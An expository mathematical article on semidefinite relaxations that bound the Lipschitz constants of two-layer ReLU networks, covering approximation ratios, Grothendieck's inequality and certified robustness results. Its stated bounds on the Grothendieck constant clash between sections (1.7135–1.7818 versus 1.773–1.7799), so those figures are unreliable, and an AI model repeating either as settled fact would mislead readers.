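# Approximation ratios of semidefinite relaxations for ReLU network bounds

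## Sensitivity of ReLU networks and what an approximation ratio guarantees

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Small, deliberate changes to an image can flip a classifier's answer, and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant guarantees that no change below a certain size can do this. For networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, t), finding the constant exactly is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every network unless P = NP. Verifiers, the programs that prove properties of networks, therefore compute an upper bound, often by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices. An approximation ratio is a proved limit on the factor by which such a bound can exceed the true value. Some semidefinite bounds have a ratio below 2, but for some other quantities, a polynomial-time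 method with any fixed ratio would imply P = NP.

### Networks, gradients and perturbations

A two-layer ReLU network takes a vector x of d numbers and feeds it to n hidden units. Unit r has a weight vector w_r and a number b_r, its bias, and it computes ReLU(w_r·x + b_r), where the dot stands for the sum of products of matching entries. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

f(x) = u₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + u_n ReLU(w_n·x + b_n).

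A unit is on at x if the input to its ReLU is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern y is a vector with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. As long as the pattern stays the same, f is linear up to a constant, and its gradient is the sum of the vectors a_r = u_r w_r over the units that are on. This sum equals Ay, where A is the matrix with columns a_r.

The network f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) has a₁ = (2, 2) and a₂ = (−1, 2). At the input (1, 0), both units are on, the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 4). The gradient is (2, 2) where only the first unit is on, (−1, 2) where only the second is on, and zero where both are off.

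This network's sensitivity depends on how we measure a change in its input. The ℓp norm of a perturbation δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.1 can shift every input by up to 0.1, which is a common model for tampering with pixels. A small perturbation changes the output by g·δ, where g is the gradient. Hölder's inequality gives |g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some nonzero δ always achieves equality. The ℓq norm, called the dual norm of ℓp, is therefore the right one for measuring gradients: ℓ1 for ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ2 for ℓ2, and ℓ∞ for ℓ1.

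For the gradient (1, 4), the three dual norms are 5, √17 ≈ 4.12 and 4. Raising both inputs by 0.1 from (1, 0) increases the output from 1 to 1.5, which is five times the size of the perturbation. If the perturbation's ℓ1 norm is limited to 0.1, the largest possible increase is 0.4, achieved by raising only the second input.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient over all inputs where the gradient exists. For this network under ℓ∞ perturbations, the activation patterns give dual norms of 5, 4, 3 and 0, so the constant is 5.

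### Certifying a margin

A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class c with the highest output. For every other class j, the difference f_c − f_j is a ReLU network with a single output. If this difference equals m at x and its Lipschitz constant is at most L, no perturbation smaller than m/L can reduce it to zero. The smallest m/L over all other classes is a certified radius, within which the prediction cannot change. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, work with single-output networks for this reason.

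One can also use a single Lipschitz constant L, measured from ℓp to ℓp, for the whole vector of outputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the radius is then at least m/(2^(1−1/p) L), where m is the gap to the runner-up. The factor 2^(1−1/p), which is √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞, comes from applying Hölder's inequality to a difference of two outputs.

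Either way, an overestimate of L is safe because it only shrinks the radius, but an underestimate could certify a prediction that an attacker can flip. Sampling gradients at many inputs produces underestimates, so it cannot replace an upper bound.

### The true constant and the formal constant

The true Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over the activation patterns that occur at some input. A network with n hidden units has 2^n combinations of active and inactive units, but often far fewer occur. Each unit switches on or off at a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into a number of cells that grows no faster than n^d. For example, with a one-dimensional input, ten units have at most ten switching points, so at most 11 of the 1,024 patterns occur.

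Visiting every cell gives the exact constant, which is feasible for two or three inputs but not for an image. Froese, Grillo and colleagues showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that this enumeration is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the assumption that testing logical formulas for satisfiability takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the argument no longer rules out a faster method. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so the refutation does not give verifiers a faster method.

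Most verifiers sidestep the question of which patterns occur. They let every hidden unit be on or off independently of the rest, and the largest gradient norm under that freedom is the formal Lipschitz constant:

formal constant = the maximum of ‖Ay‖_q over all y with entries 0 or 1.

Allowing fractional entries between 0 and 1 would not change the formal constant, since a norm is convex and a convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner. The patterns that occur are among the candidates, so the formal constant is never below the true one. The formal constant does not depend on the biases, although they influence which patterns occur.

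Two networks with one input show how the formal constant can exceed the true one. The first, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), equals x, so its true constant is 1. Its units contribute a₁ = a₂ = 1 (the two minus signs in the second term cancel). No input turns both units on at once, but the formal constant includes that pattern and is therefore 2. The second network, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), is zero everywhere, so its true constant is 0. Here a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. The units always switch together, but the formal constant is 1 because it includes patterns in which only one is on.

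So no fixed factor links the two constants in general, even when the true constant is nonzero. For example, the network ReLU(x) − 0.999 ReLU(x) has true constant 0.001 and formal constant 1, a ratio of 1,000. Replacing 0.999 with a number closer to 1 can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

In other networks, the formal constant equals the true one. This happens when the weight vectors w_r are linearly independent, because every pattern then occurs at some input. Wang and colleagues give an example with real data, though they do not present it that way. They trained a two-layer network with 16 hidden units on the MNIST images of handwritten digits and measured it under ℓ∞ perturbations. The largest gradient norm among 200,000 random inputs, which cannot exceed the true constant, was 175.24. A search through all 2^16 patterns, which yields the formal constant, also gave 175.24. With 784 pixels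 per image and only 16 units, one would expect the weight vectors to be independent, but this can't be assumed for wide networks.

That search took 4.8 seconds, and each additional hidden unit doubles the work. With 64 units, the same program would take more than 40 million years.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact ℓ2 constant of a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, such as deciding whether three colours suffice for a graph. Under the standard hypothesis P ≠ NP, no such algorithm exists. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, maximising σᵀHσ over vectors σ with entries between 0 and 1, where H is a positive semidefinite matrix of full rank. They write H as a sum of terms h_i h_iᵀ and choose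 the network's weights so that the gradient at pattern σ is (h₁·σ, …, h_n·σ), whose squared length is σᵀHσ. Because H has full rank, every pattern occurs, so the true and formal constants agree on these networks and the hardness applies to both. Froese and colleagues extended the result to every ℓp norm. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, showed that the ℓ2 problem stays hard without biases, with all output weights equal to 1 and at most nine nonzero entries in each first-layer weight vector.

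### Relaxation by semidefinite programming

A relaxation replaces a hard maximisation problem with an easier one that allows more solutions. Every solution to the original problem is still allowed, so the new maximum is an upper bound on the original one.

To relax the problem for the formal constant, we first write each on/off choice as y_r = (1 + s_r)/2, where the sign s_r is +1 or −1. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, after some algebra, the problem becomes choosing signs s_i to maximise a sum of terms b_ij s_i s_j (for ℓ2, the maximum is the square of the constant). The relaxation then replaces each sign s_i with a unit vector v_i, in as many dimensions as needed, and each product s_i s_j with the inner product v_i·v_j. Signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line.

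Replacing the signs s_i with unit vectors v_i makes the problem tractable because it can then be written in terms of the matrix X with entries X_ij = v_i·v_j. This matrix has 1s on its diagonal and is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀXz is never negative, since zᵀXz is the squared length of the sum of the z_i v_i. Conversely, every positive semidefinite matrix with 1s on its diagonal arises from some set of unit vectors. The objective, the sum of b_ij X_ij, is linear in X, so the problem is now a semidefinite program (SDP), which optimizes a linear objective over positive semidefinite matrices under linear constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms solve SDPs to any desired precision, as Khot and Naor (2011) explain in *Grothendieck-Type Inequalities in Combinatorial Optimization*. In the original sign problem, X must also have rank one because it equals ssᵀ. The SDP drops this constraint,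 as Wang and colleagues note.

A network small enough to check by hand shows the effect. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be three unit vectors in the plane at 120° to each other, and let f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + ReLU(w₃·x). The three vectors sum to zero. Away from the switching lines either one or two units are on, and since w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, the gradient has length 1 in both cases. The true and formal ℓ2 constants are both 1. In terms of signs, the squared gradient length is

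¼ (3 − s₁s₂ − s₁s₃ − s₂s₃).

Three signs cannot all differ from one another, so the best choice has two alike and one different. The pairwise products then sum to −1, and the expression equals 1. Three unit vectors pointing 120° apart give a larger value, because every inner product is −½ and the expression equals 1.125. No arrangement of unit vectors exceeds this, since the squared length of v₁ + v₂ + v₃ cannot be negative. The SDP bound on the constant is therefore √1.125 ≈ 1.061, about 6% too high.

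### What a ratio adds to soundness

An upper bound is sound if it is never less than the quantity it bounds. Soundness alone is a weak property, since 10¹⁰⁰ is a sound bound for most networks trained in practice.

The cheapest bound in wide use multiplies the norms of the network's weight matrices, and Luo and colleagues describe it as typically loose. How loose has no limit, even with two layers. Consider f(x) = (1/K) ReLU(Kx₁) + K ReLU(x₂/K) for some K above 1. The K's cancel, so the function is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) whatever K is, and its ℓ2 constant is √2. The product of norms is about K². At K = 100 the bound is 10,000 for a true value of 1.41. (The formal constant is immune to this rescaling, because it depends only on the products u_r w_r.)

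The norm product also becomes a looser bound with depth in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux fitted networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer to synthetic data. For networks this small, a fine grid search comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. At four layers, the norm product was 33.04 and the grid search gave 6.56. At ten layers, the values were 19,248 and 17.1.

An approximation ratio excludes this behaviour. A method has ratio C for a quantity L if its bound B satisfies

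L ≤ B ≤ C·L

on every network of the class in question. The left inequality is soundness, and the right one is what the ratio adds. For the formal constant of two-layer networks under ℓ∞ perturbations, the SDP has such a ratio, the Grothendieck constant, which is less than 1.783. Individual networks may fare much better. On the 16-unit MNIST network the SDP bound of Wang and colleagues was 185.18, less than 6% above the formal constant of 175.24, while the norm product gave 578.54. But that comparison was possible only because someone could search all the patterns. The ratio also covers networks with thousands of units, where nobody can.

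Because the SDP bound is at most 1.78 times the formal constant, it certifies at least 56% of the radius that the formal constant would. Suppose the margin is 3 and the formal ℓ∞ constant is 100, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The formal constant certifies a radius of 3/100 = 0.03, or about 7.7 steps on the 0–255 grey scale. The SDP bound is at most 178.3, so it certifies a radius of at least 0.0168, or about 4.3 steps.

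The ratio also gives a lower bound on the formal constant, so an SDP bound of 178.3 proves that the constant is at least 100. If the SDP fails to certify some radius ρ, the exact formal constant could not certify 1.783ρ. Certifying a radius that large requires looking at which activation patterns occur, or at a smaller region of inputs. If the bound had no known ratio, a failed certificate would not rule out certifying 1.783ρ with the formal constant, because the bound could be loose by an unknown factor.

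The discussion above concerns the formal constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), any sound bound on the formal constant is at least 1, so the certified radius is finite even though no perturbation changes the output. A ratio means little unless the reader knows which of the two constants it refers to.

Hardness of approximation results show that computing a quantity even to within a factor C is NP-hard. Khot and Naor report one for the ∞→1 norm of a matrix A, the largest ℓ1 norm of As over sign vectors s, which is closely related to the formal ℓ∞ constant: no polynomial-time algorithm has a ratio below 13/12 unless P = NP. Sharper limits long depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is that, for systems of equations of the form x_i − x_j ≡ c_ij modulo a prime, it is NP-hard to tell systems where some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations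 from systems where every assignment fails nearly all. An OpenAI model proved it in 2026, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the proof together with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that, for a whole range of problems, the theorem makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than the semidefinite relaxation. Ratios that older papers call optimal "assuming the Unique Games Conjecture" are therefore now optimal assuming only P ≠ NP. For three-layer networks, approximating the true Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard.

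## Two-layer networks under ℓ∞ perturbations: a bound within the Grothendieck constant

Under ℓ∞ perturbations, the formal constant of a two-layer network is the largest ℓ1 norm of Ay over all patterns y of zeros and ones, where A = Wᵀ diag(u) and the rows of W are the weight vectors w_r. Wang and colleagues rewrote this maximum as half the ∞→1 norm of a slightly larger matrix. That norm has a semidefinite relaxation with a known approximation ratio, and the same ratio holds for the network's formal constant.

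### From activation patterns to a matrix norm

The ∞→1 norm of a matrix M, written ‖M‖∞→1, is the largest ℓ1 norm of Ms over vectors s with entries +1 and −1. The formal constant has the same shape, except that the entries of y are 0 and 1. Let e be the vector of all ones and substitute y = (e + s)/2:

‖Ay‖₁ = ½ ‖As + Ae‖₁.

The vector Ae is the gradient with every unit on. It does not depend on s, so the right-hand side is not yet an ∞→1 norm. Wang and colleagues remove the obstacle with one more sign τ, and maximise

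½ ‖As + τAe‖₁

over s and τ together. With τ = +1 this is the original expression. With τ = −1, flipping τ and every entry of s turns the vector inside the norm into its negative, which has the same length, so the extra sign adds no new values. And As + τAe is just the matrix [A | Ae], meaning A with the extra column Ae, multiplied by the sign vector (s, τ). Therefore

formal ℓ∞ constant = ½ ‖[A | Ae]‖∞→1.

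The network 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) from the previous section has columns (2, 2) and (−1, 2), and the extra column is (1, 4). Taking all three signs positive gives the vector (2, 8), whose ℓ1 norm is 10. No other choice of signs gives a larger norm. Half of 10 is 5, which matches the constant found earlier by listing patterns.

Using ‖A‖∞→1 directly, without the extra column, also gives a sound bound, but it can be twice the formal constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the matrix A is the row (1, −1), whose ∞→1 norm is 2, while the formal constant is 1. A relaxation of ‖A‖∞→1 would have this factor of 2 on top of its own error.

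### The semidefinite program and its ratio

The ℓ1 norm of a vector v is the largest value of t·v over sign vectors t, reached when each t_i matches the sign of v_i. Write M for [A | Ae], which has d rows and n + 1 columns, and let s now include τ as its last entry. The formal constant becomes

½ max Σ M_ij t_i s_j,

where the sum runs over all rows i and columns j. Every term contains one sign that belongs to a row and one that belongs to a column. The relaxation replaces each row sign t_i with a unit vector p_i and each column sign s_j with a unit vector q_j:

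SDP bound = ½ max Σ M_ij p_i·q_j.

To put this in the standard form, collect the inner products of all these vectors in a square matrix X with n + d + 1 rows, listing the q_j first and then the p_i. The program is

maximise ½ tr(GX) subject to X ⪰ 0 and X_kk = 1 for every k,

where X ⪰ 0 means that X is positive semidefinite, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and G has M in its lower left corner and zeros everywhere else.

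The relaxation replaces hidden unit r's value y_r, which is 0 or 1, with the vector z_r = (q_r + q_{n+1})/2, which equals q_{n+1} when the unit is fully on and zero when it is fully off. The condition y_r² = y_r, which forces y_r to be 0 or 1, becomes z_r·z_r = z_r·q_{n+1}. Many other vectors also satisfy this condition, so a unit can be partly on, and its vector can point in a different direction from its neighbours' vectors. All of the relaxation's error comes from these extra vectors.

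Grothendieck's inequality limits the error. For every real matrix M, of any size,

max over unit vectors of Σ M_ij p_i·q_j ≤ K_G · max over signs of Σ M_ij t_i s_j,

where the Grothendieck constant K_G is the smallest number for which this always holds. Its exact value is unknown, but Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, place it between 1.7135 and 1.7818. Applying the inequality to M = [A | Ae] and halving both sides gives

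formal constant ≤ SDP bound ≤ K_G · formal constant.

The factor on the right does not grow with the number of inputs or hidden units, and the bound holds for any weights. Wang and colleagues thus prove that a polynomial-time algorithm approximates the formal ℓ∞ constant of every two-layer network within a factor of K_G.

### From matrices back to networks

The reduction also runs the other way. Take any matrix B with columns b₁, …, b_n and consider the network

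f(x) = |b₁·x| + … + |b_n·x|.

Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), f is a two-layer network with 2n hidden units, all with output weight 1. Its matrix is A = [B | −B], so Ae = 0. Let y_j and y′_j be 1 if the corresponding unit of pair j is on and 0 if it is off. The pair then contributes (y_j − y′_j) b_j to the formal gradient, with a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1. The gradient's norm is convex in these coefficients, so it reaches its maximum when each is −1 or 1, and the formal constant of f equals ‖B‖∞→1.

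Any polynomial-time method with ratio C for the formal constant would therefore have ratio C for the ∞→1 norm too, since one could build this network from the matrix and run the method on it. The limit of 13/12 that Khot and Naor report for the ∞→1 norm thus also applies to networks. Raghavendra and Steurer showed a much stronger limit in 2009, that a ratio below K_G is NP-hard to achieve for the ∞→1 norm if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. Wang and colleagues pointed out that their own ratio matches this limit. The conjecture is now a theorem, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio below K_G for the formal ℓ∞ constant unless P = NP.

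The pair construction also shows, without assuming P ≠ NP, that no analysis of the same SDP can lower its ratio below K_G. In the relaxed problem for f, the coefficient of b_j is the vector (q_j − q′_j)/2, where q_j and q′_j are the unit vectors of the pair. Its length is at most 1, and again by convexity the maximum occurs at length exactly 1. So the SDP bound for f equals the SDP value of the ∞→1 norm of B, and the two overestimate by the same factor. By the definition of K_G, some matrices bring this factor arbitrarily close to K_G, and each of them gives a network on which the SDP bound is equally loose.

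Wang and colleagues instead prove hardness through the cut norm of a matrix, which is the largest absolute value of the sum of the entries where a set of rows crosses a set of columns. They add a row containing the matrix's column sums and use the columns of the enlarged matrix as the weight vectors of a network whose output weights are all 1. Switching on a set of hidden units selects a set of columns, and the gradient then consists of the row sums over those columns, together with their total. If the positive row sums add up to P and the negative ones to −N, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is P + N + |P − N|, which is twice the larger of P and N. The formal constant is therefore exactly twice the cut norm. Alon and Naor showed in 2004 that the cut norm is MAXSNP-hard, which implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee some ratio above 1 unless P = NP. This network needs only one hidden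 unit per column, instead of the two needed in the construction with absolute values.

### Two networks by hand

The smallest interesting case of the pair construction is

f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| = 2 max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

The second form makes the true constant obvious. If each input moves by at most δ, the larger absolute value moves by at most δ and f by at most 2δ, so the constant is 2. The matrix B has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the formal constant is the maximum of

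t₁s₁ + t₁s₂ + t₂s₁ − t₂s₂

over signs. Each of the four terms is +1 or −1. Each sign occurs in two of them, so their product is −1 whatever the signs are, and the terms cannot all be +1. The sum is therefore at most 3 − 1 = 2, and the formal constant equals the true one.

With unit vectors the expression is p₁·(q₁ + q₂) + p₂·(q₁ − q₂). It is largest when p₁ and p₂ point along the vectors they multiply, which gives ‖q₁ + q₂‖ + ‖q₁ − q₂‖. The squares of these two lengths always add up to 4, so their sum is at most 2√2, with equality when q₁ and q₂ are at right angles. All four terms then equal 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, whereas with signs each term must be 1 or −1. The SDP bound is therefore 2√2 ≈ 2.828, which is 1.414 times the exact constant of 2. With a margin of 1, the exact constant gives a certified radius of 0.5 and the SDP bound gives 0.354.

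For the network with columns (2, 2) and (−1, 2), the same program is almost exact. With only two inputs there are only two vectors p₁ and p₂, and the bound depends on their inner product c alone. A column (a, b) of M contributes √(a² + b² + 2abc), so the three columns (2, 2), (−1, 2) and (1, 4) give

½ (√(8 + 8c) + √(5 − 4c) + √(17 + 8c)).

At c = 1, where the vectors coincide, this equals 5, the formal constant. The maximum is about 5.0025, near c = 0.95, so the SDP overestimates by 0.05%. The other network also has two inputs and small whole-number weights, but its error is 41%.

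### The same program in 2018, without a ratio

Verifiers were using this SDP before anyone had connected it to Grothendieck's inequality. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) applied it to f, the score of a wrong class minus that of the right one. The change in f from an image x to a perturbed image is the integral of its gradient along the straight line between them. If no pixel moves by more than ε, this change is at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient on that line. The paper then replaces this local maximum with the formal constant, and the SDP follows after a change of variables to signs. The argument works for any activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1. For sigmoid units, whose slope never exceeds ¼, the bound shrinks by a factor of 4.

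Raghunathan and colleagues modelled their 2018 relaxation on MAXCUT, the problem of splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Goemans and Williamson proved a ratio for the SDP relaxation of MAXCUT in 1995, but it requires nonnegative edge weights, so it does not carry over to networks, whose weights can be positive or negative. The 2018 paper gives no ratio for its own SDP, which Wang and colleagues describe as a heuristic treatment of a hard quadratic problem. Wang and colleagues also show that this SDP always has the same value as theirs, since it uses the symmetric matrix G + Gᵀ with a factor of ¼ where theirs uses G with a factor of ½. The guarantee of K_G therefore also applies to every certificate from 2018.

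Implementations of the 2018 paper's program should start from its formula in sign variables, not the matrix printed just after it. That matrix attaches the all-ones vector to the inputs instead of the hidden units. Taken literally, it would give an unsound bound of 1 for the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose ℓ∞ constant is 2.

The SDP depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution per pair of classes serves the whole test set. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500 hidden units on MNIST, and a general-purpose solver took about 10 minutes per pair, or 8 hours for the 45 pairs of digits. This is too slow to repeat at every step of training, so they switched to the dual problem. Slightly simplified, it works like this. Let S be the symmetric matrix G + Gᵀ, with D = n + d + 1 rows, and choose any numbers c₁, …, c_D. For every X that the SDP allows,

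tr(SX) ≤ D · λ + c₁ + … + c_D,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of S after subtracting each c_k from the k-th diagonal entry. Every choice of the c_k gives a sound bound, and the best choice gives the SDP value. Training can therefore adjust the c_k along with the weights, at the cost of one eigenvector computation per step, and it can stop at any time with a valid certificate. Later work on larger networks returned to this idea: *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* recasts Lipschitz SDPs as eigenvalue problems because standard solvers run out of memory and time.

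The network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained this way misclassified 4.2% of clean test images. For perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, the certified upper bound on its error was 35%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient to search for harmful perturbations, raised the error to about 15%, so the true worst-case error lies between these two values.

The certificate was much weaker on networks trained in other ways. They tested one that Kolter and Wong had trained against a bound from linear programming. PGD produced 22% errors on it, the linear-programming bound guaranteed at most 26%, and the SDP guaranteed only at most 93%. The relaxation can account for at most a factor of 1.783 in each certified radius. Any shortfall beyond that comes from the formal constant, which covers every input at once, while each linear program applies only to the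 neighbourhood of one image.

### How tight the bound is on trained networks

Wang and colleagues implemented their SDP in a tool called GeoLIP and tested it on two-layer MNIST networks with 8 to 256 hidden units. They trained each network for 10 epochs, and all exceeded 92% test accuracy. The constants below are for the output that scores the digit 8, and the running times are averages over the ten digits.

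For comparison, they computed the norm product and sampled gradients at 200,000 random inputs. They also ran Latorre, Rolland and Cevher's LiPopt, which bounds the same formal constant through polynomial optimisation.

| Hidden units | SDP bound | Sampled lower bound | SDP ÷ sampled | LiPopt | Norm product | SDP time (s) | LiPopt time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 142.19 | 134.76 | 1.06 | 180.38 | 411.90 | 21.5 | 1,533 |
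| 16 | 185.18 | 175.24 | 1.06 | 259.44 | 578.54 | 22.3 | 1,572 |
| 64 | 287.60 | 253.89 | 1.13 | 510.00 | 1,207.70 | 31.7 | 1,831 |
| 128 | 346.27 | 266.22 | 1.30 | 780.46 | 2,004.34 | 42.2 | 2,055 |
| 256 | 425.04 | 306.98 | 1.38 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 | 70.9 | 2,690 |

For the networks with 8 and 16 units, a search through all patterns returned the same value as sampling. On these two networks, the SDP overestimates the formal constant by 5.5% and 5.7%, far below the theorem's limit of 78%. LiPopt overestimates it by 34% and 48%.

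The formal constant is unknown for the wider networks, but it is at most the SDP bound. At 256 units, LiPopt's value is 2.38 times the SDP bound, so it is at least 2.38 times the formal constant. The norm product is likewise at least 6.3 times the formal constant. Both factors are above K_G, so neither method, as run here, has a ratio as good as the SDP's.

The SDP was also much faster, although some of the gap may come from the solvers, since LiPopt used Gurobi and GeoLIP used MOSEK. The SDP's running time little more than tripled from 8 to 256 units, probably because the 784 pixels account for most of the rows of X, which has 793 rows for the smallest network and 1,041 for the largest. GeoLIP's dual version, which extends to deeper networks, gave the same values on all five networks but took 976 seconds for the largest.

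The sampled values need more careful reading. For the 256-unit network, they establish the chain

306.98 ≤ true constant ≤ formal constant ≤ 425.04.

So the SDP bound is at most 1.385 times the true constant of this network. The theorem alone gives no guarantee about the true constant. Even for the formal constant, it gives only a lower bound of 425.04/1.7818 ≈ 238.5, which is weaker than the one from sampling.

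Wang and colleagues also observe that the ratio of the SDP bound to the sampled value stays below 1.783 on every two-layer network, and they say that this validates their theorem. This is a weak test, because the theorem compares the SDP bound with the formal constant, and the sampled value can be far below that constant. Even a ratio of 3 would have been consistent with the theorem. Nor is a low ratio, such as 1.4, evidence for networks outside the table. Sampling can detect unsoundness, since a sampled gradient that exceeded the SDP bound would show that the derivation or the solver was wrong. Wang and colleagues describe sampling elsewhere as a sanity check of this kind.

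The rise from 1.06 to 1.38 also doesn't show that the relaxation gets worse with width. Random inputs may miss the steepest regions of a wide network. With 16 units there are 65,536 possible activation patterns, fewer than the number of samples, but with 256 units the samples can cover only a small fraction of the patterns that occur. The formal constant may also differ more from the true one as the number of weight vectors grows. Either effect would widen the gap even if the SDP stayed within 6% of the formal constant.

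A quick search could separate these explanations. It starts from any pattern y, sets t to the signs of Ay, switches on exactly the units with a_r·t > 0, and repeats with the new pattern. No step can lower ‖Ay‖₁, and the final value is a lower bound on the formal constant, whether or not any input produces the pattern. If many random starts led to values near 425, the relaxation would be nearly exact on this network and the gap would have another source.

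For certification, the size of these constants matters more than the gap. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the SDP bound for the 256-unit network limits the change in the score for the digit 8 to 42.5 under a perturbation of 0.1 per pixel. The sampled gradient shows that even the exact Lipschitz constant could not lower this limit below 30.7. This agrees with the 2018 finding by Raghunathan and colleagues that their certificates were useful only on networks trained to keep the bound small.

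## Grothendieck's inequality: its proof, its constant and its optimality

The guarantee for the formal ℓ∞ constant depends on the size of K_G and on whether another polynomial-time method could improve on it. Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1953 that K_G is finite, and Jean-Louis Krivine proved in 1977 that it is at most 1.7822. Krivine's proof also gives an algorithm for converting the vectors of an SDP solution into signs. In October 2026, new work placed the constant between 1.773 and 1.7799. In the same month, OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which the optimality of K_G depends.

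### Rounding with a random hyperplane

Let M be any matrix, and let p_i and q_j be unit vectors that maximise Σ M_ij p_i·q_j, with maximum V, the SDP value. To prove the inequality, it is enough to find signs t_i and s_j such that Σ M_ij t_i s_j ≥ V/C, where the constant C is the same for every matrix. This also proves that K_G ≤ C.

The simplest way to assign signs to the vectors p_i and q_j is to split space with a random hyperplane through the origin. The hyperplane's normal vector g has independent standard normal entries. Each p_i and q_j gets the sign of its dot product with g, so vectors on the same side share a sign.

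Consider two unit vectors p and q at an angle θ. Only the plane that contains both of them matters, and the hyperplane meets that plane in a line with a uniformly random direction. The line separates p from q with probability θ/π. The product of their signs is therefore −1 with probability θ/π and +1 otherwise, so its average is 1 − 2θ/π. Since p·q = cos θ and arcsin(cos θ) = π/2 − θ, this gives

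average sign product = (2/π) arcsin(p·q).

On the network |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| from the previous section, almost every random cut produces optimal signs. The best vectors have inner product 1/√2 where the matrix entry is 1, and −1/√2 where it is −1. The arcsine of 1/√2 is π/4, so each of the four terms averages (2/π)(π/4) = ½ and the sum averages 2. No choice of signs gives more than 2, so almost every cut must give exactly 2.

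Rounding can fail for other matrices because the arcsine is not linear. It keeps about 64% of a small inner product, 67% of an inner product of 0.5, and all of an inner product of 1. If every term M_ij p_i·q_j were non-negative, each would keep at least 2/π ≈ 0.637 of its value, and the ratio would be π/2. But negative terms may keep their full value while positive ones shrink, which can turn a positive sum negative. For example, if the matrix has the single row (5, −2), and p·q₁ = ½ and p·q₂ = 1, the vectors give 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, but the signs give 5/3 − 2 = −1/3 on average.

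Those vectors are far from the best for that matrix, since the best vectors reach 7. For the best vectors, plain hyperplane rounding does keep a fixed fraction of the SDP value. The proof uses an argument that *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* (Heilman, Jones and Malavolta, 2026) applies to rounding rules in general. The k-th tensor power of a vector lists all products of k of its entries, with repeats allowed. The k-th tensor powers of p and q have inner product (p·q)^k, so tensor powers of unit vectors are also unit vectors. The sum Σ M_ij (p_i·q_j)^k is therefore also a value the SDP can attain, so it lies between −V and V.

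Now expand the average sign product as a power series:

(2/π) arcsin x = (2/π)(x + x³/6 + 3x⁵/40 + …).

Its coefficients are positive and add up to 1. The linear term contributes 0.637V to the rounded sum, and the remaining terms can subtract at most 0.363V. At least 0.273V is left, which proves that a universal constant exists and that K_G ≤ 3.66.

Grothendieck's upper bound was better, sinh(π/2) ≈ 2.301, and it also follows from the arcsine formula. Let a_ij be the average sign product for p_i and q_j, so that p_i·q_j = sin(πa_ij/2). If we draw k independent hyperplanes and multiply each vector's k signs together, the average product for the pair becomes a_ij^k. So Σ M_ij a_ij^k is an average of the objective over choices of signs, and it lies between −S and S, where S is the maximum of the objective over all choices of signs. Expanding the sine term by term gives V ≤ (π/2 + (π/2)³/3! +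 (π/2)⁵/5! + …) S, and the series in brackets is sinh(π/2).

### Krivine's transformation

Krivine's idea is to bend the vectors before cutting, so that the arcsine straightens them again. Suppose we can replace the p_i and q_j with new unit vectors p′_i and q′_j whose inner products are

p′_i·q′_j = sin(c p_i·q_j)

for some constant c below π/2. A random hyperplane then gives an average sign product of (2/π) arcsin(sin(c p_i·q_j)) = (2c/π) p_i·q_j. Every term shrinks by the same factor, whatever its sign, and the whole sum averages exactly (2c/π)V. Some choice of signs must do at least as well as the average, so K_G ≤ π/(2c).

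The new vectors come from the power series of the sine,

sin(cx) = cx − c³x³/3! + c⁵x⁵/5! − …

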